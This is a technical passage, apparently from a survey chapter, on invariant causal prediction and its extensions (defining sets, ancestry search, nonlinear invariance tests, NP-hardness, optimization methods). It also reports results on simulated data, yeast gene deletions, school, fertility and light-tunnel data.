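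The results depend on how strong the interventions are. If an intervention on a real parent is weak, the test may wrongly accept the empty set, and the strategy then permanently discards that parent. In additional simulations with shifts half as large, 50 rounds were not enough for this strategy to recover the parents reliably. Such errors waste experiments but do not add false causes to the output, because ICP's guarantee holds whichever targets are chosen.

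The loop also needs several observations from each experiment. The yeast data, with one measurement per deleted gene, would not support it.

### Getting more out of the accepted sets

Sometimes no further experiment is possible, but the accepted sets contain more information than their intersection. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, show this with United Nations data on fertility. The response is a country's fertility rate, the environments are continents, and there are nine candidate causes. At α = 0.1, a nonlinear version of ICP accepted three sets:

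- under-five mortality alone
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per person

No variable is in all three, so ICP returns the empty set. The two mortality rates are so highly correlated that one can often replace the other.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore report defining sets. A defining set shares at least one variable with every accepted set, and none of its proper subsets does. In this example, every defining set must include under-five mortality, because one accepted set contains only that variable. Infant mortality is in both of the other accepted sets, so it forms a defining set with under-five mortality. Each of the other six defining sets contains under-five mortality, either imports or urban population from one of those accepted sets, and one of education spending, exports and GDP from the other.

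If the true set of parents is among the accepted sets, every defining set contains at least one parent. All seven claims are therefore true simultaneously with probability at least 90%, without further correction. This guarantee depends on the assumptions, in particular that the continent affects fertility only through the nine variables. Heinze-Deml and colleagues call their choice of variables debatable.

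A defining set can also suggest which variables to change together. For Nigeria in 1993, the accepted models did not all predict an effect from changing either mortality rate alone, because each rate is missing from some of them. All of them predicted higher fertility when both rates were increased together.

Defining sets cannot help in version A, because no set shares a variable with the empty set. They help when the accepted sets are all nonempty but have no variable common to all of them. Suppose that in a small sample from version B the test accepts {X1}, {X1, X3} and, by mistake, {X2, X3}. The intersection is empty, but the defining sets are {X1, X2} and {X1, X3}, and each contains the parent X1.

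### Searching for ancestors instead of parents

Mogensen and colleagues settle for finding ancestors of Y rather than its parents. They call an invariant set minimally invariant if none of its proper subsets is invariant, and their method, invariant ancestry search, returns the union of all such sets. In a chain where the environment changes X1, X1 causes X2 and X2 causes Y, both {X1} and {X2} are minimally invariant. ICP returns nothing here, while invariant ancestry search returns X1 and X2, which are both causes of Y.

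The union includes only ancestors of Y, for a reason found in a proof by Peters and colleagues. If an invariant set contains non-ancestors of Y, at least one of them is not a cause of any other variable in the set. Under faithfulness, the set stays invariant when that variable is removed, because the removal opens no path between the environment and Y. A minimal invariant set therefore contains no non-ancestors. This holds even with hidden variables. Without hidden variables, the union is also invariant and contains everything ICP would return, so it gives a stable prediction where the intersection may not.

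In version A, however, the empty set is minimally invariant, so ancestry search also returns nothing. It recovers causes that ICP misses on paths from the environment to Y, and version A has no such paths.

Ancestry search also lacks ICP's main protection, which is that wrongly accepting a set can only shrink the intersection. In ancestry search, the same error can add a false cause to the union. If the test failed to reject {X3} in version B, the minimal sets would be {X1} and {X3}, and the output would include X3, an effect of Y. The guarantee for ancestry search therefore holds only in the limit of large samples, for a test that eventually rejects the relevant non-invariant sets, and it requires a correction for the number of sets. Mogensen and colleagues also test the empty set at a much stricter level, so that the search proceeds only if the environments clearly affect Y.

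On the yeast data, ancestry search tested the empty set at a level of 10⁻¹² and considered only single genes as explanations. It found 23 pairs of a gene and a supposed cause, and held-out deletion experiments confirmed 7. ICP had found 8 pairs on the same data, and 6 were correct by the same criterion. At levels of 10⁻¹⁵ and below, more than 80% of the pairs from ancestry search were correct, but it found at most five. Some of the 16 unconfirmed pairs could still involve real ancestors, because an effect that passes through several genes may be too weak for the criterion to detect. Even so, the yeast results favour ICP for anyone who has to act on the pairs found.

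### When the parents are the smallest invariant set

If the environments are varied enough, there is only one minimally invariant set, and it consists of the parents. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, states conditions under which the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the parents of Y and no descendant of Y. There are three:

- **Modularity.** No environment changes the equation for Y.
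- **Parent activation.** For every set that lacks a parent, the distribution of Y given that set differs between some two environments.
- **Descendant activation.** For every set that contains a descendant of Y, the distribution of Y given that set differs between some two environments.

Modularity alone ensures that the parents form an invariant set, and that adding non-descendants keeps it invariant. The two activation conditions rule out all other sets. They come close to assuming the conclusion, since each declares a class of sets non-invariant. The theorem is useful because it separates the two conditions, which fail in different experiments. Version A violates both. In the chain from the environment through X1 and X2 to Y, only parent activation fails, because {X1} is invariant without containing the parent X2.

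Parent activation can fail even when every parent changes. If Y levels off at high values of its causes, a large shift in one parent can push Y onto the flat part of the curve, where changes in the other parents no longer affect it.

Descendant activation can fail when a child of Y keeps the same equation in every environment. Patel's sufficient condition for activation is that, for each descendant, some environment changes an equation on a directed path from Y to it. If a child is connected to Y only by a direct arrow, the changed equation must be the child's own. In version B nothing changes the equation for X3, and {X1, X3} is invariant although X3 is a descendant of Y. The claim that invariant sets contain no descendants therefore depends on the experiments being thorough, and it doesn't cover a child if no environment changes the child's own equation or that of any variable between Y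 and the child. ICP drops such children, although they can make predictions more accurate.

Patel's simulations satisfy the activation conditions by construction, but the parents are still hard to find. With 1,000 candidate variables, four parents and 2,000 observations, choosing the smallest accepted set gave an average of 0.62 false causes per run. Taking the intersection of the accepted sets gave no false causes but found only 41% of the parents. With 1,000 observations, the intersection averaged 0.38 false causes because the test sometimes rejected the true parents. Each average comes from only eight runs. When Patel removed parent activation, the intersection returned almost nothing.

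## Testing invariance in nonlinear models and searching many variables

ICP needs a reliable test of invariance and enough computing time to apply it to every set of predictor variables. In realistic problems, both are often lacking. Relations between variables may be curved, and the response may be a yes-or-no outcome or a survival time, which makes invariance harder to test reliably. A genetic dataset can have thousands of predictor variables, which is too many to test every set.

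### Invariance without a linear equation

A set S is invariant when Y is independent of the environment E given X_S, the variables in S. Peters and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a nonlinear version of H(S), in which Y = g(X_S, ε) in every environment, with the same function g and the same distribution for the noise ε, which is independent of X_S. E can also be a continuous variable, such as time.

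This condition compares environments only at values of S that occur in more than one of them. If version B shifted X1 by 20 instead of 2, the values of X3 in the two environments would hardly ever overlap. A linear test would still reject {X3}, because it extends each regression line into the range of the other environment. A test that allows any curve would have almost no shared values of X3 at which to compare the environments, so strong interventions, which help a linear test, can make a flexible test fail to detect a difference.

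But a linear test can fail badly when the relations are curved. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give an example in which it makes ICP select an effect of Y. The noises e1, eY and e2 are normal with equal variances, and the environment shifts X1:

X1 = E + e1, Y = X1 + 0.5X1² + eY, X2 = −X1 + 0.5X1² + Y + e2

Substituting the equation for Y gives X2 = X1² + eY + e2. X1 and X2 therefore determine the sum eY + e2, and the best guess at eY is half of it. The best prediction of Y is X1 + 0.5X1² + 0.5(X2 − X1²). The squared terms cancel, leaving X1 + 0.5X2, so {X1, X2} passes the linear test. The true set {X1} fails because the slope of a straight line fitted to a parabola depends on where the data lie. With unlimited data no other set passes, so ICP returns both variables.

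The cancellation requires finely tuned coefficients, but it is common for curvature to make a linear test reject the parents. ICP's guarantee requires the model to be correct only for the parents.

### Six tests and what they miss

Heinze-Deml and colleagues compare six kinds of test that allow curved relations.

| Test | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Dependence between Y and E given S, using a flexible measure of similarity | The sample size needed for an accurate error rate depends on the unknown distribution |
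| Residual prediction | Whether S and E can predict the residuals of a flexible regression of Y on S | Requires additive noise of a known shape |
| Environment prediction | How well S predicts E, with and without Y | Requires near-optimal predictions |
| Target prediction | How well S predicts Y, with and without E | Misses changes in the noise variance alone |
| Residual distribution | The residuals of one pooled regression, environment by environment | Requires constant noise variance and misses some changes in slope |
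| Conditional quantiles | How often Y exceeds its predicted quantiles in each environment | Misses changes that leave these frequencies the same |

The residual distribution test is a nonlinear analogue of Method II. The most successful version fits a generalized additive model, a sum of smooth curves, one per variable. It uses a Wilcoxon test to compare the typical value of the residuals between environments and Levene's test to compare their spread. In simulations, this version was always at least close to the best of the six. The test works only for categorical environments. For continuous ones, Heinze-Deml and colleagues suggest residual prediction.

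This test can miss a change in how Y depends on X. Suppose Y = 2X + N in one environment and Y = −X + N in the other, with equal amounts of data and the same symmetric distributions of X and N. The pooled regression has a slope of 0.5, so its residuals are 1.5X + N in one environment and −1.5X + N in the other. These have identical distributions, so the test accepts {X} even though the slope has changed sign. (The printed version of this example has less noise in the second environment, which would let the test detect the change.) Checking whether the residuals correlate with X within each environment would detect the sign change.

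The same test can also reject the set of Y's parents. In the earlier example Y = X1 + X1·eY, {X1} is invariant, but shifting X1 changes the residual variance, so a test that assumes constant noise variance would reject {X1}.

### Why no test works for every distribution

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that these weaknesses are unavoidable. Suppose a test of conditional independence for continuous variables rejects with probability at most 5% under every distribution where conditional independence holds. Then it also rejects with probability at most 5% under every distribution where conditional independence fails. Such a test therefore has no useful power against any violation, since rejecting at random 5% of the time, without looking at the data, would do at least as well. This is true at any sample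 size, even if the variables are bounded.

The proof starts with data in which {X1} is clearly not invariant and hides the environment E in the digits of X1. It changes the tenth decimal place of X1 so that the digit is even in one environment and odd in the other. The change is too small to affect the test's decision in practice. But the exact value of X1 now determines the environment, so E adds no further information about Y, and {X1} is invariant. A valid test has to accept {X1} as invariant on the altered data at least 95% of the time, so it does so about as often on the almost identical original data.

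The theorem applies to ICP because it holds even when the environment variable E is categorical. It does not apply to sets whose variables take only a few values, since one can then test independence separately at each combination of values. It also does not apply to the empty set, for which a permutation test that shuffles the environment labels has the correct error rate under any distribution.

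For continuous variables, we have to rule out some distributions in advance. In the altered data, the curve relating Y to X1 jumps back and forth with every change in the tenth decimal place of X1, and few people would object to excluding such a curve. Linear ICP excludes it by assuming a straight line, and nonlinear tests do so by assuming some smoothness.

### The generalised covariance measure

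Shah and Peters propose a test that assumes two regressions are reasonably accurate, an assumption that is easier to judge. For two environments, coded as E = 0 and E = 1, the test has three steps.

1. Regress Y on S with any suitable method and compute the residuals.
2. Regress E on S, which estimates the probability that an observation comes from environment 1, and compute the residuals.
3. Multiply the two residuals of each observation to get R, and compute T = √n × mean(R) / sd(R).

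If S is invariant, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a test at the 5% level rejects S when T is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The approximation requires the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. With 10,000 observations, this roughly means both errors should be well below 0.01. Many flexible regression methods can achieve this because neither regression has to be very accurate by itself.

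In Version B, the signal the test can detect is the average of R, which equals the change in intercept times the variance of E that remains once S is known. For the empty set, this is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. For {X1, X2}, the intercept changes by −1.5, but the environment can usually be inferred from X1 and X2 together. The remaining variance is only about 0.05 on average, so the signal is −0.08. For {X1} and {X1, X3}, the signal is zero, as it should be.

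The signal can also be zero for sets that are not invariant. When the slope changes from 2 to −1, the products are positive on one side of X = 0 and negative on the other, and they average to zero. The test also misses changes in the noise variance alone, for a similar reason. One remedy is to test several transformed variables at once, such as E·X or Y², and use the largest statistic. Shah and Peters provide a threshold for this maximum. The same approach handles more than two environments.

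### Yes-or-no, count and survival outcomes

*Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2023) introduces TRAMICP, which extends ICP to binary, ordered, count and continuous responses. The method also allows censoring, such as when a patient leaves a survival study before the event of interest, if the reason for leaving carries no information about the outcome. TRAMICP uses transformation models, in which the probability that Y is at most y is F(h(y, x)) for a fixed distribution function F and a function h that increases with y. Logistic regression and the Cox model for survival times are special cases.

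One of its tests applies the generalised covariance measure with a different residual for Y, called the score residual. In a logistic regression, this is Y minus its fitted probability. The other, TRAM-Wald, adds E and its interactions with the variables in S to the model and tests whether all the added coefficients are zero. The interaction between E and X would reveal the change in slope that the plain covariance measure misses. But TRAM-Wald applies only to models with linear, additive effects of the variables.

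### Sequential data without known environments

In a time series, interventions may begin and end at unknown times. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters, 2017) therefore looks for sets of variables S for which the distribution of Y given S stays constant over time, so the user doesn't have to specify the environments.

Splitting the series once would be valid, because Y cannot affect the passage of time, but the split could miss every shift. Suppose the shifts in version B occur in every second month of a two-year series. The first and second years then contain the same mixture of shifted and unshifted months, so every set of predictors looks invariant between them and ICP selects no variables. Comparing individual months would reveal the shifts, but each comparison would use fewer observations. In a time series, the predictors must also include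 earlier values of Y whenever those values influence the current one.

### What test errors do to the output

ICP can return a false cause only if the test wrongly rejects the set of true parents. Wrongly accepting another set can only shrink the output. Both errors can occur with flexible tests, because they need more data to detect a violation of invariance and because any bias in the fitted curve can look like a difference between environments.

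Heinze-Deml and colleagues ran ICP with each test on simulated data from 1,240 settings, with 100 to 5,000 observations and a fixed graph of six variables. On average, every test kept the probability of naming a false cause below 5%. But this was partly luck, since the tests may have rejected the true parents more than 5% of the time. Even when a test rejects the true parents, ICP names no false cause if the test also rejects all the other sets or if the sets it accepts have no false cause in common. For one response variable, ICP did worse with 5,000 observations than with 2,000, probably because the larger sample made a small bias in the fitted curve statistically significant, so the test rejected the true parents too often.

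Low power was the more common problem. Heinze-Deml and colleagues score the output by its Jaccard similarity to the true set of parents, which is the number of variables in both sets divided by the number in either. The highest score was about a third when the response had one parent and about a tenth when it had three.

Their fertility analysis gave better results. They left out one continent at a time and predicted the change in fertility from 1973 to 2008 in each of its countries. Intervals from nonlinear ICP with a guaranteed coverage of 80% contained the true change for 88% of countries. Intervals from a random forest on all variables contained it for only 61%, and simple intervals based on the average change on the other continents for 68%. At the 95% level, however, the simple intervals contained the true change for exactly 95% of countries, so causal modelling was not needed to reach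 the intended coverage.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues recommend linear ICP where there is good reason to expect linear relations, because it should have more power than nonlinear ICP. One can also start with linear ICP and switch to the nonlinear version if it rejects every set, but one then has to split the significance level α between the two.

### Screening and limits on set size

With p predictor variables, there are 2^p subsets to test for invariance. At a millisecond per test, testing every subset takes 17 minutes for 20 variables, 12 days for 30, and over 35,000 years for 50.

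The usual remedy is to screen the variables first, keeping only those that look most useful in an ordinary regression, and then run ICP on them. If screening keeps all the parents with probability at least 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − α − δ the output contains only parents. This holds even if screening and testing use the same data, because the probability of making either error is at most the sum of their probabilities.

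Keeping δ small is difficult because a regression gives more weight to precise effects than to noisy causes. Suppose Y = X1 + eY had a single child, X2 = Y + e2, whose noise e2 had variance 0.01. The regression would give X2 a coefficient of 0.99 and X1 a coefficient of 0.01, so X1 could easily fail the screening. Losing a true parent can also lead ICP to report a false one. In the earlier example, Y had the parents M and L, K caused L, and the environments shifted M and K. Without L, the only invariant set is {M, K}, and ICP would report K as a direct cause.

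Another option is to test only small sets. With 100 variables there are 166,751 sets of at most three, which is manageable. But if Y has more than three parents, ICP never tests the full set of parents, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### How hard the search is in principle

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that any algorithm is very unlikely to avoid the exponential search in general. Their problem has two environments, and the algorithm knows the exact covariances of all the variables in both. It only has to decide whether any nonempty set of variables has the same least-squares coefficients in both environments, with at least one nonzero coefficient.

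Checking whether a proposed set of variables is invariant takes only two regressions, but deciding whether an invariant set exists is NP-hard. The proof translates 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical clauses, into covariance matrices. A polynomial-time algorithm for the invariance problem would therefore solve 3SAT in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

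Gu and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even when the data identify a best invariant set, so the difficulty does not come only from competition among many invariant sets. This version of the proof uses a randomized reduction. The problem also remains hard when each variable is correlated with only a few others, when violations of invariance are large, and under the stricter definition of invariance that ICP uses.

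These worst-case results do not show that typical datasets are hard, and fast algorithms may still exist under extra assumptions. But collecting more data would not remove the computational difficulty, because the theorem holds even when the algorithm is given the exact covariances. Gu and colleagues conclude that, if P ≠ NP, the estimation error of any polynomial-time method can shrink arbitrarily slowly in the worst case. Choosing variables for an ordinary sparse regression is also computationally hard, but the lasso quickly gives reasonable predictions in that setting even when it selects the wrong variables.

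Their own method relaxes exact invariance by adding a penalty to the pooled squared error. The penalty is larger for variables whose inclusion makes predictions differ more between environments. A setting k limits the computation spent on these penalties. A small k is enough when the variables have a suitable simple structure, while k = p again requires an exponential search. Strengthening the penalty gradually moves the solution from the most accurate pooled regression to the invariant one.

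### Replacing enumeration with optimization

Several other methods turn the search into an optimization problem. Most of them look for the most accurate invariant set instead of the intersection of all invariant sets. This changes the target from {X1} to {X1, X3} in version B, and from the empty set to {X1, X3} in version A.

**Environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS)**, which Fan and colleagues introduced in 2024, minimizes

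pooled squared error + γ Σ_{j in S} Σ_e w_e [average of X_j × residual in environment e]²

where the w_e are weights for the environments. In a least-squares regression, the average product of the residual and each included variable is zero. The penalty therefore vanishes only if the same coefficients are the least-squares solution in every environment. The method assumes a linear relation and requires the coefficients to differ between environments for every set that contains a variable correlated with the noise in Y. It then estimates the coefficients about as accurately as an ordinary regression would, but only at the global minimum, and finding that takes an exponential search. In comparisons by Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, EILLS searched at most 15 variables after screening. A faster approximation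 rarely selected any variables at all.

**NegDRO** (Wang et al., 2024) avoids choosing sets of variables by minimizing the largest weighted sum of the environments' risks, where the weights add up to one but can be as low as −γ. With two environments, this means minimizing the larger risk plus γ times the difference between the two. NegDRO allows hidden common causes, but it assumes that the variables follow a linear structural causal model and that interventions only add shifts or noise.

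Equal risks are a weaker requirement than equal coefficients, so NegDRO needs environments that differ in more ways. In version B without an intercept, its solution for large γ approaches 0.23X1 + 0.13X2 + 0.43X3, which has a risk of 0.43 in both environments because the effects of the two shifts on the prediction error cancel. If a new environment shifted only X2, by 10, the risk would rise to 2.2. Zhang and colleagues ran NegDRO on simulations with up to 100 variables, but the coefficients changed between environments as well as the noise, which NegDRO's assumptions do not allow. NegDRO also does not select variables, so its accuracy at finding parents is hard to compare with that of other methods.

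**Bayesian invariant prediction**, by Wu and colleagues, gives each set S a posterior probability proportional to its prior probability times

Π g(y | x_S) / p_e(y | x_S)

where the product runs over all observations. Here p_e is the distribution of Y given S fitted to one environment, and g is the one fitted to the pooled data. For an invariant set the two nearly agree, while for any other set the product shrinks exponentially as the data grow. Wu and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on the true set if only one set is invariant.

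In version B, both {X1} and {X1, X3} are invariant, and more data would not distinguish them. With equal prior probabilities and a linear normal model, the typical odds are about 1.6 to 1 in favour of {X1}, because it has one fewer coefficient to fit separately in each environment. The probability of being a cause would thus be close to 1 for X1 and typically about 0.4 for X3. Unlike ICP's output, these probabilities depend on the prior and do not limit the rate of false causes.

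The exact method also has to evaluate 2^p sets. A variational approximation estimates only one inclusion probability per variable. Wu and colleagues ran it on all 6,169 genes of a yeast dataset, the largest problem that any of these methods has been applied to. They report that it predicted more accurately than the alternatives, which needed screening first. In smaller simulations by Zhang and colleagues, however, the exact method often failed to recover the parents, so the approximation is not the only source of error.

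### Mixed-integer programming

Zhang and colleagues measure how far a set is from invariance with a score. For each pair of environments, they fit separate regressions on S and add the squared differences between their coefficients to the squared difference between their risks. Their estimator minimizes

pooled squared error + γ × score(S) + λ × number of variables in S

A binary variable for each predictor indicates whether S includes it. If these variables could take any value between 0 and 1, the problem would be convex and easy to solve, and its minimum would be a lower bound for the original problem. A solver can therefore fix some of the variables, compute the bound for all sets consistent with those choices, and discard these sets together if the bound is higher than the objective value of the best set found so far. If it stops early, it can report how far the current solution could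 be from the optimum. The number of steps may grow exponentially in the worst case, as expected from the hardness theorem.

The same score gives a test for individual causes. For each variable, the solver finds the lowest score among the sets that omit it. In version B, with a constant among the predictors, the score is the squared change in intercept. The lowest score without X1 is 0.44, for {X3}, so no invariant set omits X1. The set {X1} omits both X2 and X3 and has a score of zero. With enough data, the test therefore selects only X1, as ICP does, while the estimator selects {X1, X3}. The test requires a bootstrap threshold, divides α by the number of variables, and controls false selections only in large samples.

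Comparing coefficients can detect violations that Method II misses. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, X1 causes both Y and X2. The slope of Y on X2 is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, but the residuals of the pooled regression have the same distribution in both. Method II therefore accepts {X2} as well as {X1}, and because these sets share no variable, ICP identifies no causes of Y. Method I would detect the difference in slopes because it predicts each environment using a regression fitted to the others.

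The estimator assumes a linear relation, no hidden common causes and an unchanged equation for Y. To recover the parents, it also requires that the coefficients or risks differ between environments for every set containing a variable correlated with the noise in Y. This condition is weaker than the one for EILLS, which requires the coefficients to differ. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an effect of Y has a coefficient of 0.5 in both environments but a risk of 1 in one and 1.5 in the other. When they simulated slight variations of this example with 500 observations per environment, EILLS often selected the effect.

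They ran the exact solver on up to 50 variables with a three-minute time limit. For up to 100 variables, they used a heuristic that adds or removes one variable at a time as long as the objective improves. Where they ran both, the coefficient estimates were about equally accurate. With 20 variables and 10 environments of 150 observations each, the estimator recovered exactly the parents in more than 95% of trials over a broad range of values for γ and λ. As the number of variables grew, it found the parents substantially more accurately than the competing methods. Part of this advantage came from screening, which limited ICP to 10 variables, so it could not recover all the parents when there were more than 10.

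They also tested the methods on a light tunnel, a computer-controlled device whose causal structure is known. The response was an infrared measurement with 5 parents among 11 variables. Two of the parents had nonlinear effects, so the linear model was wrong. With enough environments, the heuristic still had the best balance of true and false discoveries. A neural-network method designed for nonlinear relations found none of the parents, even after more than 1,000 seconds of computation.

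## Results of invariant causal prediction on simulated, genetic and school data

In most tests of causal discovery, ICP has identified few false causes but missed many true ones. Simulations can measure both kinds of error because the true causes are known. Few real datasets allow this check. The main one comes from yeast, where deleting a gene shows whether it affects another gene.

### Simulations with known causes

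Peters and colleagues drew 100 simulation settings at random and generated 1,000 data sets for each. The models were linear with normal noise and had 5 to 40 variables, one of them chosen at random as the response. Each data set had two environments, with 100 to 500 observations in each. In the second environment, they usually rescaled the noise of between a third and nine tenths of the variables, and sometimes changed their coefficients. They ran ICP at the 5% level without using any information about which variables had changed.

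Three of the methods compared with invariant causal prediction estimate a whole causal graph. Greedy equivalence search (GES) looks for the graph that best fits the pooled data. GIES extends GES to data with interventions, and one version was given the list of intervened variables. LiNGAM infers the direction of arrows from non-normal noise. The noise here was normal within each environment, but pooling environments with different variances produces a non-normal mixture, which LiNGAM can exploit, although no theory justifies this use.

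ICP wrongly identified a variable as a cause in at most about 5% of data sets, and often in fewer. For every other method, this rate reached 40% or more in some settings. But LiNGAM had the highest success rate at recovering the exact set of true parents in 54 settings, compared with 23 for ICP, 14 for GIES with known targets and 3 for GES. No single parameter, such as the sample size, explained which method did best.

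The intervened variables could include the response, which violates ICP's main assumption. Under the sampling rules, this should have happened nearly half the time. In those cases no set of predictors is invariant, so ICP tends to return an empty set, which avoids false causes but misses any parents the response has. However, the same rules imply that about 40% of the responses had no parents, and for these an empty set is correct.

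Responses without parents can make a cautious method look better than it is. In the nonlinear simulations by Heinze-Deml and colleagues, two of the six possible responses had no parents. One baseline ignored the data, returning the empty set 95% of the time and one random variable otherwise. Its average score was not much lower than ICP's with real tests, but it did much worse than the best tests on responses with parents.

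ICP does much better with more environments. Wu and colleagues simulated 10 predictors and never intervened on the response. With few environments, ICP usually returned the empty set. With 20 environments, it nearly always recovered the exact set of parents. It rarely named a false cause with any number of environments. With 450 predictors, ICP needed a screening step, which dropped so many parents that ICP almost never recovered the exact set, even with 40 environments. ICP also often found no set that passed its test. Wu and colleagues scored this as a failure, but Peters and colleagues' convention treats it as an empty answer with no false causes.

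ICP misses some causes partly because of the test it uses. Zhang and colleagues simulated 10 predictors, four or five of them parents, with 500 observations per environment. ICP and their own test, which compares coefficients and risks between environments, each returned only parents in more than 95% of trials, but their test found more of the parents.

### Gene deletions in yeast

The yeast data cover 6,170 genes, with 160 samples of unmodified yeast and 1,479 deletion strains. Peters and colleagues took each gene in turn as the response and used ICP to look for its causes. If ICP identifies gene A as a cause of gene B, one can check whether B's activity changes in the strain without A.

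This check is fair only if ICP runs without that strain. Peters and colleagues therefore divided the deletion strains into three blocks. To look for effects of the genes in one block, they used the unmodified samples as one environment and the strains in the other two blocks as the second. Leaving out one strain at a time would have used more data but taken 1,479 runs per response instead of three.

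A pair counts as correct if deleting A puts the activity of both A and B in the lowest or highest 1% of their ranges in unmodified yeast. In 38 of the strains, the deleted gene's own activity didn't meet this condition. By this definition, about 9.2% of random pairs are correct.

The definition is rough because one percent of 160 samples is fewer than two, and each deletion has only one measurement. It also counts indirect effects, so a correct pair doesn't confirm ICP's inference that A directly causes B.

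Peters and colleagues reduced the candidates to ten genes per response with boosting, a regression method that adds predictors gradually. They then tested sets of at most three genes, at a significance level of 1% divided by 1,479. They kept a result only if ICP identified a single cause and at least one set had a p-value above 0.1. This last condition removes responses for which no set fits well, which suggests that the model may be wrong.

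Eight of the resulting pairs could be checked, and six were correct. For the other methods, Peters and colleagues checked the eight highest-ranked pairs.

| Method | Data used | Correct pairs out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| ICP, Method II | Both environments | 6 |
| ICP, Method I | Both environments | 6 |
| GIES | Both environments | 2 |
| IDA, which bounds effects using an estimated graph | Unmodified yeast | 2 |
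| Correlation | Unmodified yeast | 1 |
| Correlation | Both environments | 2 |

If the pairs are independent, random guessing would get six or more of the eight right about once in 70,000 attempts. ICP therefore found real effects, while none of the other methods did significantly better than guessing. But eight pairs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%.

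Two errors are also more than expected under the guarantee, since the probability of even one false cause in the whole analysis should be at most 1% at the corrected level. Either an assumption failed or the rough definition misclassified a real effect. Peters and colleagues mention nonlinear relations, hidden variables and deletions that disturb other parts of the network as possible reasons. Screening could also have removed a true cause.

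The results depended on how well some set was required to fit. Lowering the threshold for this fit from 0.1 to 0.01 gave 21 pairs, 9 of them correct. Only 3 of the 13 additional pairs were correct, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in nine. When the lasso replaced boosting for screening, 5 of 8 pairs were correct at 0.1 and 8 of 17 at 0.01. Method I was less sensitive to the threshold. When it didn't have to name eight pairs, 3 of its 4 pairs were correct at 0.1 and 6 of 7 at 0.01.

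Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis on a newer version of the data, with 262 unmodified samples and five blocks. Across a range of settings for each method, ICP was the second most accurate, behind their own Bayesian method, and found the smallest share of the real effects. At the 1% level, ICP made 67 correct predictions and the Bayesian method made 371, including 27 of ICP's 67. Part of this gap comes from screening, which limited ICP to ten candidate genes per response, while the Bayesian method considered all of them.

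Wu and colleagues also examined ten response genes for which an earlier ICP analysis, repeated on 50 resampled data sets, had found stable results. Their own ICP run found the same cause for six of the ten. In four of these six cause-response pairs, the two genes are close neighbours on a chromosome. Yeast gene names include a number based on position, so the closeness is visible in pairs such as YMR103C with YMR104C and YLL020C with YLL019C. Deleting a gene can disturb its neighbour directly, so some of the confirmed effects may reflect how the deletions were made rather than how the genes regulate each other.

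### Who completes a degree

The school data cover 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 US high schools. Peters and colleagues split the pupils by distance to the nearest four-year college and used Method II with logistic regression to look for causes of completing a bachelor's degree.

The test rejected the empty set because the two groups completed degrees at different rates. It accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets. Only two variables had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero. A higher score on an achievement test raised the probability of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it.

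Every accepted set must contain these two variables, since otherwise their intervals would include zero. Only 2,048 of the 8,192 sets contain both, and the test accepted 76% of those. The data therefore provide little evidence about the other variables, such as family income. A difference in distance to college is probably too weak an intervention to tell them apart.

Both findings are plausible, but the data cannot confirm them. Peters and colleagues did not compare ICP with other methods here because the correct answer was unknown.

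### Child mortality and fertility

The fertility analysis by Heinze-Deml and colleagues has no known answer either. As described earlier, ICP returned the empty set, but one defining set implied that infant mortality, under-five mortality or both affect fertility. They then estimated what would happen if child mortality in African countries in 2013 fell to the European average. The accepted models predicted lower fertility in most of these countries, and most of the exceptions already had child mortality close to the European level.

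They cite a study of Iran that reached a similar conclusion from the timing of events. Rapid economic growth started there in 1955, fertility began to fall by 1959, and most of the change in ideas about family size came after 1967. The study concluded that lower child mortality explained at least a quarter of the decline in fertility.

*Structural restrictions in local causal discovery* (2023) examines fertility again without using environments. Its method accepts a set of variables if each is significant and the noise left after fitting Y is independent of them. Like ICP, it returns the intersection of the accepted sets. The candidates were GDP, education spending, infant mortality and continent. When the noise could affect only the level of fertility, the method rejected every set. When the spread of the noise could also depend on the predictors, the method accepted four sets, all of which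 contained infant mortality.

This agrees with the ICP analysis, but the support is weaker than it seems. Under-five mortality was not among the candidates, so it could not replace infant mortality and leave the intersection empty, as it did for ICP. Both analyses also assume that no hidden variable affects both fertility and its causes, but religious beliefs and political conditions could do so and are hard to measure. Neither analysis allows for feedback. For example, large families may raise infant mortality, and data from a single point in time would not separate that effect from the effect of infant mortality on family size.

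### A physical system with known causes

Zhang and colleagues used a light tunnel whose builders know which parts affect which measurements, so results can be checked against the true causes. It contains a coloured light source, two rotating polarizers and several sensors. The five parents of the infrared measurement are the intensities of red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarizers. The other six candidates are sensor readings of light or electrical current.

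Zhang and colleagues used a reference environment and up to nine others, drawn from 19 experiments on the tunnel, with 1,000 observations from each. They repeated this for 100 random orderings of the experiments. They scored each method by F1, which is high only if the method finds most of the parents and selects few other variables.

ICP had a lower F1 score than EILLS, the penalized regression described in the previous section, and than both of Zhang and colleagues' methods, an estimator and a test for individual causes. However, EILLS selected substantially more false causes than the estimator. The test, like ICP, is designed to limit false causes, but it had an easier task because it searched only among variables that the estimator had already selected.

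The polarizer angles also have nonlinear effects, so a linear test can reject the true parents. ICP's low score here therefore applies to linear ICP on a nonlinear system, and a nonlinear version might do better.

### Finding causes is not the same as predicting well

The tests on simulations, yeast and the light tunnel measure how many selected variables are real causes, but not how accurately a regression on those variables predicts Y in a new environment. Even the yeast test checks only whether B's activity became extreme, not how close it came to a predicted value.

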